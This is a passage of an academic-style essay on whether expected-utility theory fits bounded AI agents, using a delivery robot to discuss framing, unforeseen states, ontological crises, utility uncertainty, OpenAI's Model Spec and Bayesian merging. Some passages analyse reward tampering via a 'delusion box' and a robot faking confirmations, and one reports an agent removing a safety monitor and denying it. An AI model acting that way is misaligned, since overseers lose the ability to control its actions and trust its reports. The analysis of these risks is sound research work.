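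The conclusion doesn't follow, and what AI agents now do is strong evidence against it. Savage's restriction concerns where his theory can justify a choice. A system built with the theory's help may still perform well outside those limits, but without that justification. AI agents now accept vague requests, work for hours in software and on websites nobody prepared for them, run into errors nobody listed, and often work around them. Even in 2023 a chatbot was an odd example of a small world, since its users could type anything.

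Naudé's premise is more plausible as a description of training. The engineer fixes the possible inputs and outputs and the quantity to minimise, which makes training a small world. But the trained system doesn't have to choose its actions by weighing a list of states, so its successes outside that small world are weak evidence about whether expected-utility reasoning works there. The argument holds only for agents whose sole way of choosing is to calculate expected utilities over a fixed table, since they can't cope with situations the table leaves out. Many AI agents don't work this way, so the argument gives no reason to worry less about their goals.

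### Framing a problem and solving it

Someone or something has to draw up the table before the agent can use it. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, study this earlier step in living things. *Relevance realization* is their name for picking out the features that matter to an organism from everything it could attend to. Organisms that live in the same substance can face different problems. A paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise barely notices the water's thickness and has to deal with currents and drag instead.

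The paper makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The *framing claim* is that an agent has to turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem before it can optimise anything. The *non-computation claim* is that this framing is not computation, so no algorithm can capture it completely.

The framing claim is hard to dispute, because expected utility theory needs acts, states and outcomes but doesn't supply them. Simpler rules need framing too. If the robot follows the rule "do whatever worked last time the road was like this", it has to judge which past mornings were like this one, and different by-laws may apply on two mornings with the same weather. Rules of thumb save an agent a great deal of searching, but, as Jaeger and colleagues point out, the agent must decide what is relevant before it can apply one.

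Their main argument for the non-computation claim is a regress. If the robot searches for the table of states that will serve it best, it needs a range of candidate tables to search. Choosing that range is another optimisation problem, which needs a range of its own, and so on without end. They add that the features that might matter in a large world don't form a definite set, and that the relevant ones share no property by which a program could recognise them. Yet organisms do manage to frame their problems. So, they conclude, organisms don't do it by computation. They attribute the ability to a living thing's need to keep itself alive, which gives it goals of its own, whereas a machine has only the purposes that people gave it.

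A computationalist, who holds that cognition is a kind of computation, can accept the framing claim without accepting the rest of the argument. The regress starts only if every frame must come from a search through other frames. Organisms are finite too, and they presumably avoid the regress because evolution disposed them to notice some things and ignore others. Training can give a program the same sort of dispositions. Jaeger and colleagues regard this as framing that the programmer supplied indirectly, but by that standard evolution supplied the organism's framing.

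A program may be able to respond to the relevant features of a situation even if nobody can list them all. For example, a short program can add any two whole numbers, though nobody has listed all the sums. Similarly, a robot that can combine the concepts "road", "closed" and "robot" can represent a by-law that closes a road to robots, even if its designers never thought of such a by-law. It can't represent anything its concepts can't express, but it may be able to learn new concepts, as people do.

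Jaeger and colleagues also appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. If mathematics cannot be completely formalised, they see little reason to expect that the world can be. They may be right, but the robot only needs a table that is good enough for this morning, which takes far less than a complete theory of the town.

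They allow that an algorithm can imitate relevance realization, though never completely, and they insist that imitating a process is different from being one. That difference may matter a great deal for cognition and consciousness, their subject, but it matters less for deliveries, because a good enough imitation of framing would still put the by-law in the table. Their argument has force for artificial agents only if the imitation fails precisely in new situations, and showing that would require observing what machines do in them.

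### A state for everything else

The simplest repair is to add a column headed "something not on this list". Let q be the probability of this *catch-all* state. The expected utility of an act *a* becomes

EU(a) = (1 − q) · EU(a, if the list is complete) + q · U(a, if something else happens).

The probabilities now cover every case, but the robot still needs a value for q and a utility for each road in a situation it can't describe.

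Past surprises can help the agent estimate q. I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind can be estimated by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If the robot has met one obstacle on each of 100 trips, and four types of obstacle have appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is 4/100, a 4% chance that the next trip will bring a new type. The reasoning is that if any one of the 100 trips had come last, its obstacle would have been new only if that type appeared on no other trip, which is true of four of the trips.

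The estimate assumes that the next trip is drawn from the same source as the earlier ones. If a council starts regulating robots after the hundredth trip, the source has changed, and the robot can't use a record without by-laws to estimate how many to expect. The figure also depends on how the robot sorts its obstacles, so it must already have decided which differences are relevant. If it met one fallen oak and one fallen ash, and counts them as two types instead of two cases of "fallen tree", the number of types seen once rises from four to six and the estimate from 4% to 6%.

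The utility of an unlisted event is harder to set than its probability, because the robot has to judge the effects of something it has never thought of. Without its sensor, and with a 0.2 chance of a flood, the robot averages 20 minutes by the river and 25 over the hill. With q at 0.04, the river road's lead shrinks from 5 minutes to 0.96 × 5 = 4.8. Let d be the number of extra minutes that an unlisted event would add on the river road, compared with the hill road. The river road remains the better choice as long as 0.04 × d is less than 4.8, or d is less than 120. It is still clearly better if the worst surprise is a warden who sends the robot home, but not if the town impounds robots for the day.

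The robot could assume that surprises are equally bad on both roads. Then d is zero, and the catch-all makes no difference to the choice. People who try to do as much good as possible sometimes argue in the same way that the unforeseen effects of their actions cancel out, since we don't know which way they point. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, replies that not knowing the direction is no reason to assume an exact balance, and that any discovery would upset such a balance. A robot that learns of one by-law aimed at the river road has some reason to expect others. To calculate how far to raise d, it would need to know how likely it was to discover such a by-law, given the various things that might still be hidden from it. Discoveries are also a biased sample. If the robot goes by the river every morning, it will hear nothing of new hazards on the hill. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial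 altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, suggests that people who favour action may similarly think more readily of reasons that make action look good.

DiGiovanni therefore calculates a range of expected values for each option instead of a single number, using every defensible way of filling in what is unknown. He counts one option as better only if it does better under all of them. If the defensible values of d run from −50 to 100 minutes, the river road's lead falls from 6.8 minutes to 0.8, so the robot should take it. If they run from −50 to 300, the lead falls from 6.8 minutes to −7.2, so neither road counts as better.

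DiGiovanni is mainly concerned with people who want to benefit everyone, however distant in space and time. He argues that for them the range of defensible values is nearly always too wide to compare their options. Campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, for example, might prevent atrocities, or it might win sympathy for AI systems that then use it to take power. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that people can sometimes form a reasonable expectation about even a very difficult question. Another objection is that bounded agents are unaware of many things in everyday decisions too, and we don't conclude that they are clueless. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that everyday decisions seldom do. This seems right about delivering parcels, where an unforeseen event usually delays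 the agent by a morning at most. It suggests that unawareness is a bigger problem the further an agent's goal extends in space and time. But his test needs a range of defensible values, and if no evidence favours ending the range at 100 minutes rather than 300, the choice of range is arbitrary too.

An agent can also distrust its list without naming a catch-all. In standard theory, a guaranteed 25-minute trip is worth as much as an act that takes 25 minutes in every listed state. Modica drops this assumption. His agent suspects that the list is incomplete, so it values such an act closer to some neutral outcome. Suppose the neutral outcome is a 40-minute trip and the robot's trust in its table is 0.9. The hill road then counts as 40 − 0.9 × 15 = 26.5 minutes, and the river road as 22 instead of 20. The robot would now prefer a courier who guaranteed delivery in 21 minutes to the river road,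 which seems a sensible response to doubt. But when the robot's trust is the same for every outcome, the order of the two roads can't change, so the robot needs some idea of where its table is weak before it can favour one road because of what the table might be missing.

### Revising beliefs after a discovery

After the warden turns the robot back, it can add a column for closures. It then needs a probability for the new column. Bayes' rule can't provide one, because the old probabilities of "dry" and "flooded" add up to 1 and updating can't lower that total.

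Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the agent make room for a new state by scaling down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, so that their ratios stay the same. If the robot gives closures a probability of 0.1, "dry" falls from 0.8 to 0.72 and "flooded" from 0.2 to 0.18. Dry mornings are still four times as likely as floods. The rule follows from the requirement that a discovery not change the agent's preferences among bets on the old states. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the theory so that a discovery can also rule out states the agent used to think possible. Neither version determines whether the robot should give closures a probability of 0.1 or 0.5. Both also assume that the old outcomes keep their values, but this may fail if the discovery undermines the terms in which the goal is stated.

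Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, reject the rule as a general principle. In a summary for a Stockholm University seminar, they call it "not generally fitting", say the arguments for it are not compelling, and defend a more restricted principle. The problem is that a new possibility may explain old evidence. Suppose the flood alarm has sounded and, on the robot's usual figures, a flood is twice as likely as a dry road. The robot then becomes aware that a maintenance crew may be testing the sensor, which would set off the alarm whether or not the road was flooded. If it puts the chance of a test at one half, the probability of a flood drops from 0.67 to 0.29, just under the threshold of 0.3, so the robot should take the river road. The ratio of "flooded" to "dry" has changed from 2:1 to about 2:5, which the rule forbids.

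A defender can say that the robot applied the rule at the wrong point. Before the alarm, dry mornings were four times as likely as floods, and thinking of a test doesn't change that. The robot should keep the earlier ratio and redo the update with the new possibility included. This works here, but only if the robot has kept its old evidence and notices which parts of it the new possibility could explain.

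Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, has the agent first work out how its new set of possibilities relates to the old one, and only then assign probabilities. The probabilities can depend on which relation holds. If "dry" and "flooded" described only the river, a closure can happen in either state, so each column splits in two and the chance of a flood stays at 0.2. If "dry" meant "fit to drive on", a closure is a third state, and the chance of a flood falls to 0.18. Before the by-law the robot had no reason to distinguish these meanings, so its old table doesn't show which one applied.

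## What if the goal is stated in terms that stop fitting the world?

A goal can turn out to be ambiguous in the same way "dry" did. The robot's job is to deliver parcels, and it has always counted a parcel as delivered once unloaded. Suppose it now learns that some of these parcels reach a customer's hands while others sit on a doorstep in the rain. The robot needs probabilities for these outcomes, but it also needs to know whether a parcel on a doorstep counts as delivered. Its utility function doesn't settle this, because it was defined without distinguishing the two cases.

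A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes as described by some model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls such a model an *ontology*. An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a better model in which its goal is no longer well defined. In the paper's example, an agent that knows classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent may then predict the future better but be unable to tell which futures are good.

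Quantum theory has its own definition of temperature, but people had to work out that this was the right successor to the old one. The agent needs some procedure for doing the same. Its programmers may be unable to help, because they can assign utilities by hand only to a model they understand, and they may not understand a model the agent learned for itself.

### Translating the goal into a new model

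De Blanc's procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. Both the move and the observation can be random. The old and new models share the same actions and observations but have different states.

The translation is a function φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. The utility of a new state s is then an average of old utilities:

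U_new(s) = sum over old states r of φ(r | s) · U_old(r).

De Blanc looks for φ and a second function that translates in the reverse direction, so that each model can imitate the other as closely as possible. φ translates a state of the new model into the old one, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and the second function translates the result back. This should give nearly the same prediction as using the new model directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and a program searches for the pair of functions with the smallest total.

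He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five squares. Ten runs from random starting points produced several different solutions that no small change could improve. The best one matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second, the fourth with the old third, and the middle square with the old second and third about equally. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, which is what most people would expect.

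The ends are easy to translate because the agent can see them. Suppose instead that the designer wanted the agent on the third square of the old model, because a lamp hangs two steps from the left end. The same translation gives the fourth square of the new model a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, so the agent walks one step past the lamp. Neither model contained the designer's reason for choosing the square, so the translation could not preserve it.

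The robot's problem is small enough to work out by hand. Its old model has two states, "on board" with utility 0 and "delivered" with utility 1. Customers can confirm by phone that they have a parcel, and the robot has learned that they do so for 80% of delivered parcels. The new model has three states: "on board", "on the doorstep" and "in the customer's hands". Customers confirm every parcel handed to them but only 20% of those on the doorstep. (The old figure was an average. Three quarters of deliveries were handovers, and 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8.)

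Let m be the probability with which "on the doorstep" translates into "delivered" rather than "on board". The utility of the doorstep is then also m. If we choose m to match the confirmations, we get 0.25, because the old model predicts a confirmation with probability 0.8m and the correct probability is 0.2. We could instead match the way the states change. The best value of m is then 1, because a parcel on the doorstep stays where it is, as a delivered parcel does, whereas a parcel on board changes state when the robot unloads it.

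| New state | Utility if we match confirmations | Utility if we match changes |
|---|---|---|
| On board | 0 | 0 |
| On the doorstep | 0.25 | 1 |
| In the customer's hands | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose nobody answers the door. The robot can leave the parcel on the step, or take it home and try once more, with a 60% chance of handing it over. Trying again is worth 0.6, so the robot takes the parcel home if m is 0.25 and leaves it if m is 1.

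De Blanc's total includes both kinds of mismatch, so it is a compromise between them. But in each direction it has one term for every action and only one for observations. Adding actions would therefore tend to give changes more weight, even though the customer's wishes would be the same. He calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. A faster method would still have this problem, because the robot needs to know what the customer wants and the two models describe only what happens to parcels.

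### How much the designer has to know

The designer can also leave the goal partly open from the start. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes an agent that first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from that model. The designer doesn't know what the model will look like, so the goal starts out as a *specification*, a description that the agent must match to something it has learned. If the goal is that John Smith be healthy, the agent has to find the parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health.

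Hibbard distinguishes three cases by what the designer knows beforehand. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can define utility directly in terms of it. The physical world is too complex for that, but the designer knows that it contains people, buildings and pollution, and can describe them in words, pictures or tables of numbers. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible, because the designer doesn't know of anything in the environment that a specification could describe.

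Hibbard argues that a designer who knows nothing about the environment can't rely on a utility function over observations, because the designer can't tell which observations would be good. Using a reward signal doesn't avoid this problem, because a designer who knows that the signal accurately indicates what the agent should do already knows something important about the environment.

Hibbard puts both people and practical AI systems in the middle case, and expects designers to write specifications flexible enough to work. A specification can still match nothing in the agent's model, or match several things, and the match may change as the agent learns more. Hibbard leaves the matching to research on recognising objects from descriptions. That research can help an agent pick John Smith out of a crowd, but it helps less in the doorstep case, where the robot knows exactly where the parcel is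 and is unsure only whether it counts as delivered.

### Goals that form along the way

De Blanc and Hibbard both treat a change in what the goal means as a problem to solve. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) treat forming and changing goals as more basic to intelligence than achieving them. They criticise Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, because it assumes an agent that is separate from its environment and already has a goal. Weinbaum and Veitas think intelligence begins earlier, when a system is still becoming a distinct agent and working out which problems to solve. They call this process *open-ended intelligence*.

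Weinbaum and Veitas call it absurd to try to keep the definition without favouring any particular goal by giving the agent a universal goal that includes all the others, because whatever the agent did to achieve some of these goals would work against others. They argue that an agent needs a particular point of view before it can act intelligently, and that it may acquire one only gradually. When two agents meet without knowing each other's goals, they add, the goals of both may take shape as they interact. For example, two delivery robots that keep meeting on a narrow bridge might settle into taking turns. A defender of the standard model would call this a way to deliver promptly, and would be right unless the robots kept taking turns after this stopped saving time.

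The AI researcher Ben Goertzel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. He still finds the definition useful for building systems, but in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) he doubts that it will suit very advanced ones. He objects that Yudkowsky's ideal agent, which always tries to maximise its utility function, could never learn something that made it see its old goals as the product of a poor understanding of the world. As children develop, he says, they get better at what they already do and also become interested in fundamentally different things. In his view, goals are only a rough guide to how any real mind behaves.

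This is a good description of children, and expected-utility theory explains little about where goals come from. But that doesn't rule out defining intelligence by the ability to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter average an agent's performance over many environments, each with its own reward, so they don't need a universal goal. We can test two agents on the same range of tasks even if their own goals later change.

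Weinbaum told Goertzel that competence and goals evolve together and can't seriously be separated. Goertzel now takes a weaker position than this. In the 2026 debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Liron Shapira asked him about the claim that at least one possible AI system combines extreme intelligence with a distasteful morality. He said it was probably true but beside the point, since people don't build minds at random. He also wants developers to make compassion one of an AI's top-level goals from the start. If the claim is true, competence and goals can be separated, and the remaining disagreement is about how often they will be.

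### Ways to keep a utility function

The simplest way to protect a goal from a change of model is to define it over observations, because the robot's sensors keep giving the same kinds of readings whatever it comes to believe about parcels. Hutter's AIXI, for example, maximises the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc objects that designers care about the outside world, for which the reward is only a proxy, and that the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the reward.

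Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made this worry precise with a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, the box always gives the maximum of 1, and the agent assigns probability p to the box existing. By the bounds Hibbard reports, using the box is worth at least p, and ignoring it is worth at most 0.8p + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds five sixths, and if the box exists, exploring will raise p. A robot rewarded for each confirmation would likewise gain by sending the confirmations itself.

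An agent with one of Hibbard's model-based utility functions has a reason not to fake its own observations. If a delivery robot's goal is to get the parcel into the customer's hands, and its history makes it 90% likely that the parcel is there, the utility is 0.9. A fake confirmation doesn't move the parcel, and it makes the robot's records less reliable. In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent has to match a hidden variable that it can infer from two visible ones. The environment departs from its regular pattern 1% of the time, so the agent has to keep watching and leaves the delusion box alone. In a perfectly predictable environment, it would lose this reason once it had learned the pattern. Tying the goal to a model of the world provides this protection, but also exposes the goal to an ontological crisis.

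A utility function defined over whole histories of observations and actions can express more goals, including Hibbard's. But any behaviour maximises some function of this kind, so the designer still has to choose one and needs terms in which to describe it.

Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about its own utility function. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that the customer regards a parcel on the doorstep as delivered. Leaving it there has a utility of 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.5. Taking it home is still worth 0.6. If the robot can ask her first, it will leave the parcel when she says yes and take it home when she says no, for an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Asking is therefore worth up to 0.2, which gives the robot a reason to consult her that it would lack if it were sure of its goal. It still maximises expected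 utility, but it treats the customer's opinion as another unknown.

This works well when the robot has the right candidates on its list. If the customer has a third view, for instance that a doorstep is fine for books but not for medicine, the robot faces the problem of unlisted states again. It must also assume that her answers reflect what she wants. And if one candidate goal counts minutes and another counts lost parcels, the average depends on how many minutes the robot treats as equal to one parcel, which it can't determine by learning more about roads or rivers.

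One can also give the agent a higher-level goal that governs how it revises the others. Goertzel, in *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond*, treats expected-reward calculations as a tool for particular contexts, which an agent should use only after reconsidering what its actions and rewards are. The higher-level goal he proposes has two parts, to preserve oneself as an individual and to grow into something one can't yet understand. He argues that this goal rules out turning the universe into paperclips, because that would destroy the agent too. But nearly any other revision would satisfy it, so it gives the agent little guidance. Goertzel himself describes the goal as self-contradictory, and thinks that people can often tell afterwards what such a system was pursuing but can't generally predict what it will pursue after its next transformation.

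The goal "Revise the delivery goal in whatever way best serves the customers" gives more guidance, but the word "customers" can also become unclear. If a customer's AI assistant orders a parcel the customer has never heard of, the robot has to decide which of them it is serving.

A higher-level goal also has to stay stable while the agent changes. Hibbard shows that, under the usual assumptions, an agent free to change its utility function won't. But the agent judges the change by its present utility function, which it can't do if that function no longer applies to its model. In the debate with Shapira, Goertzel said he had convinced himself mathematically that a sufficiently advanced system could keep its goals stable while rewriting itself, but had not managed to prove this for systems of barely human intelligence. Those early systems would be the first to rewrite themselves.

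### Values instead of instructions

OpenAI faces a practical version of this problem with its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on using conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. The revision also drops most of the detailed rules on style. Most of the remaining rules are defaults that users and developers can change within firm limits that protect people, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook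 around five core values* (2026).

In Hibbard's terms, the five values are specifications for a world that the designers know only in part. A model has to match words such as "harm" and "intent" to what it learned in training. These words will apply to more new situations than "delivered" does, but leave more to interpretation. A passage of the new Spec, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns against mistakes in both directions. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody anticipated, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

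This resembles the example of the robot that asks about the doorstep, but it goes further. The surer the robot is of the answer, the less it gains by asking. If it is 99% sure that the customer doesn't mind, the answer adds only 0.006 to its expected utility, and it won't ask if asking lowers utility by more than that. Under the Spec, the user decides even when the model is almost certain what the user will choose.

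The Spec does abandon the utility function as a way of writing down a goal. Mowshowitz describes its values as principles and rules of action, and points out that they often conflict. OpenAI provides no numerical weights for combining them into a single number for each outcome. OpenAI had also said in *our approach to the model spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own. The models are to follow a chain of command instead, even where some people would dislike the result in a particular case.

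A utility function could still describe the behaviour of a model that follows the Spec, provided the model's choices were consistent enough. The function would be defined over histories, with a heavy penalty for crossing a firm limit or overriding a user's decision. A limit that no benefit could outweigh would violate the continuity axiom, but in practice it would be hard to distinguish from a very large penalty. However, nobody could write this function out without first deciding how the model should act in each new kind of case, so it can't help with those decisions. OpenAI leaves them to judgement that it hopes to instil by training, and it admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin reports that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many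 of the examples added to the Spec have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases.

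## Do unreliable priors wash out as data come in?

Even if the robot's list of states is complete and its goal is clear, it still has to start from a prior. Defenders of the expected-utility model say that data will correct a bad prior, which statisticians call *washing out*.

Imagine two delivery robots that arrive in a town with no flood records. The optimist expects floods on 10% of mornings and the pessimist on 90%. Both treat the flood rate as an unknown constant and hold a Beta prior over it, from a standard family of distributions for unknown proportions. A robot with a Beta(a, b) prior reasons as if it had already seen a flooded mornings and b dry ones. After n mornings with k floods, its estimate of the flood rate is

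(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The optimist's prior is Beta(1, 9) and the pessimist's is Beta(9, 1). Both look at the river every morning, whichever road they take, so after n days their estimates differ by 8/(10 + n). The gap is 0.8 when they arrive, 0.073 after 100 days and 0.008 after 1,000.

If the river floods on 20% of mornings, evenly spaced, the pessimist's estimate drops below the threshold of 0.3 after 60 days, and both robots then take the river road. Until then the pessimist spends 25 minutes a day going over the hill, when the river road would have averaged 20, so its prior adds five hours of travel in all.

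A robot can recover from a far worse prior than that. Suppose it considers only two flood rates, 0.2 and 0.6, and starts with odds of a million to one against 0.2, the true rate. Each dry morning doubles the odds in favour of 0.2, and each flood divides them by three. With floods on a fifth of mornings, these odds grow by a factor of about 1.4 a day and become even after about six weeks.

So a wrong prior does little damage here, unless it gives the truth a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise. It also helps that the river's flood rate never changes and that the robots see the river even on days when they avoid it. An agent whose choices limit its data may not see what it avoids.

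### The merging theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Let P and Q be two agents' priors over all the infinite sequences of observations they might see. Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, so the agent with prior P rules out nothing that the agent with prior Q thinks possible. After both have seen the same n observations, let d(n) be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event. The theorem is that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then d(n) shrinks to zero with probability 1 under Q.

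If the condition holds in both directions, each agent is certain that the two of them will come to agree. The optimist and the pessimist meet the condition in both directions because both of their priors allow for every flood rate between 0 and 1.

The distance d(n) is demanding because it covers claims about the whole future as well as the next observation. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, simulates two agents with Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1) priors who watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for heads on the next toss differ by about 0.01, but d(n) is still 0.23. In another simulation, merging was slowest when heads came up on less than 0.4% of tosses, because the agent who expected many heads had given such low rates almost no probability. An agent that badly overestimates how often a rare hazard occurs may therefore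 stay too cautious for a long time.

The two robots' estimates can also converge on the wrong value. Suppose both robots trust a brochure's claim that the river floods on at most 25% of mornings, and they give every higher rate a probability of zero. If the true rate is 60%, both estimates approach 25%, and both robots keep taking the river road, which averages 40 minutes, even though the hill takes 25.

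The theorem also applies to truth if we let Q stand for the process that produces the floods. An agent's forecasts then approach the true probabilities, as long as its prior rules out nothing that can happen. This condition is stricter than it looks. As QuantEcon points out, a Beta prior gives probability zero to any exact long-run rate, so it fails the condition when the rate is exactly 0.2. By a different theorem, the robot's forecast for tomorrow still approaches 0.2, so its deliveries don't suffer, but it will always give probability zero to the true claim that the long-run rate is exactly 0.2.

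### Priors that rule out different things

The two agents' priors have to be compatible before any data arrive. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) show how much this requires in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* by proving the theorem with bets. Suppose one robot is certain that the flood rate is 0.2 and another is certain that it is 0.4. Each day, the first pays the second $7 if the river floods and receives $3 if it doesn't. By its own probabilities, each expects to win $1 a day, because 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1 and 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 3 = 1. Each is therefore certain that it will come out ahead in the long run, which the other thinks is impossible.

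Miller and Sanchirico show how to construct such bets whenever two agents go on disagreeing by more than some fixed amount, so agents who agree on what is possible can't go on disagreeing in this way. But agreeing on what is possible means agreeing from the start about how every such series of bets could turn out, which is a strong assumption.

A prior that seems to favour no outcome can still rule out almost every hypothesis. Suppose a robot records whether a river floods each morning, and it gives all possible records of the same length equal probability. The robot is then certain that the river will flood on half of all mornings in the long run, and even after a thousand mornings without a flood, it still gives a flood tomorrow a probability of one half.

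Miller and Sanchirico (1997), in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, show that if we draw two agents' priors at random, under a broad definition of "at random", the chance that the agents will ever come to agree even about the next observation is zero. Almost surely, one is certain of something that the other thinks impossible. Real agents don't get their priors at random. Two robots from the same factory have much the same prior, and people share a world and a long evolutionary history. When such agents agree, though, the agreement comes from what they already shared, and Bayes' rule only preserves it.

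Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that a rational agent cannot avoid ruling things out, because there are too many infinite records. Every prior over these records gives probability zero to some events, and there is no single prior with respect to which all the others are absolutely continuous.

Nielsen and Stewart also work out what happens when two priors are only partly compatible. Suppose the optimist gives probability 0.7 to its usual model and 0.3 to a timetable on which a mill opens its sluice every Monday and Thursday, and the river floods only on those days. The pessimist has only its Beta prior, which gives probability zero to any such exact pattern continuing for ever. By Nielsen and Stewart's theorem, the optimist must give probability 0.7 to eventual agreement, with d(n) going to 0, probability 0.3 to *polarization*,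 with d(n) going to 1, and probability zero to any outcome in between.

If the timetable is real, the optimist soon takes the hill road on Mondays and Thursdays and the river road on other days, averaging 14.3 minutes. The pessimist sees the same floods but estimates a rate of two in seven, or 0.286. This is just below the threshold, so it ends up taking the river road every day, averaging 24.3 minutes, and more data will never close the gap.

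Zaffora Blando proves in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* that agents with computable priors expect their opinions to merge if they agree on which infinite records are random. Roughly, a record is random if no program could find a statistical irregularity in it. She interprets this agreement as a shared belief about how uniform nature is. Sharing such a belief is more natural than agreeing on which events have zero probability, but it requires at least as much agreement, and the agents need it before they see any data.

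### When every hypothesis is false

The pessimist's problem is a misspecified model, one in which none of the hypotheses is true. A Bayesian agent with such a model can become increasingly confident in a hypothesis that is merely the least bad of those it has. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. De Blanc used the same measure of mismatch to translate goals between models.

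The hypothesis that is least bad in this sense may still lead a robot to choose the worse road. Suppose the robot considers only two flood rates, 2% and 50%, when the true rate is 20%. The 2% hypothesis is numerically closer to the truth, and a robot that believed it would take the river road, which is the better one. But floods are so improbable under this hypothesis that each one counts heavily against it. After 100 mornings with 20 floods, the record is about 38,000 times more probable under the 50% hypothesis. The robot therefore takes the hill road every day, and further data make it more confident in that choice.

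The posterior may not settle at all. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that it ends up confined to a set of hypotheses, and gave an example in which it never converges within that set. This happens if the robot considers only the rates 20% and 80% and the true rate is 50%. Each flood multiplies the odds on 80% by four and each dry morning divides them by four, so the odds wander at random. The robot will keep switching forever between being almost certain of one rate and almost certain of the other.

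The obvious remedy is to add hypotheses when the old ones fit badly. Sterkenburg and de Heide, in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, find that one proposal for doing this loses the guarantee that the agent's beliefs will merge with the true hypothesis, and they offer another method that keeps a version of the guarantee. Someone still has to think of the true hypothesis, and Bayes' rule doesn't help with that. Bervoets, Faure and Renou argue that, in the same setting as Berk's, an agent learning on its own may even benefit from departing from Bayes' rule.

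### When agents disagree about what the data mean

Shared evidence can push two reasonable agents apart. Two robots think a flood as likely as not, and then they hear the alarm from a sensor that never makes a mistake if it is wired correctly. One robot is 90% sure that it is. The other is 90% sure that somebody wired it backwards, so that it sounds when the road is dry. The alarm raises the first robot's probability of a flood to 0.9 and lowers the other's to 0.1. (The arithmetic is the same as in an example that Nielsen and Stewart give about a coin toss.)

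These robots can find out how the sensor is wired by looking at the road a few times. Agents can't do this if they never see the state they care about. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even very little uncertainty about what the signals mean can then produce a large and permanent disagreement.

Suppose the river road crosses a bridge that may be weakening, and a gauge on the bridge clicks on some mornings. Robot A is 99% sure that the gauge clicks on 69% to 71% of mornings if the bridge is weak, and on 29% to 31% if it is sound. Robot B is 99% sure of slightly different ranges, 79% to 81% and 19% to 21%. Both assign a 1% probability to the gauge being useless, in which case any frequency is equally likely whether the bridge is weak or sound. Both start with even odds that the bridge is weak.

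The gauge clicks on 70% of mornings. Robot A now puts the odds on a weak bridge at about 5,000 to 1. A frequency of 70% fits neither of Robot B's ranges, so Robot B concludes that the gauge is useless and stays at even odds. The two robots agree about how often the gauge will click in future, as the merging theorem implies, but they will never agree about the bridge. Each could have predicted this disagreement before the first click, because each was nearly certain that it would learn the truth and that the other wouldn't.
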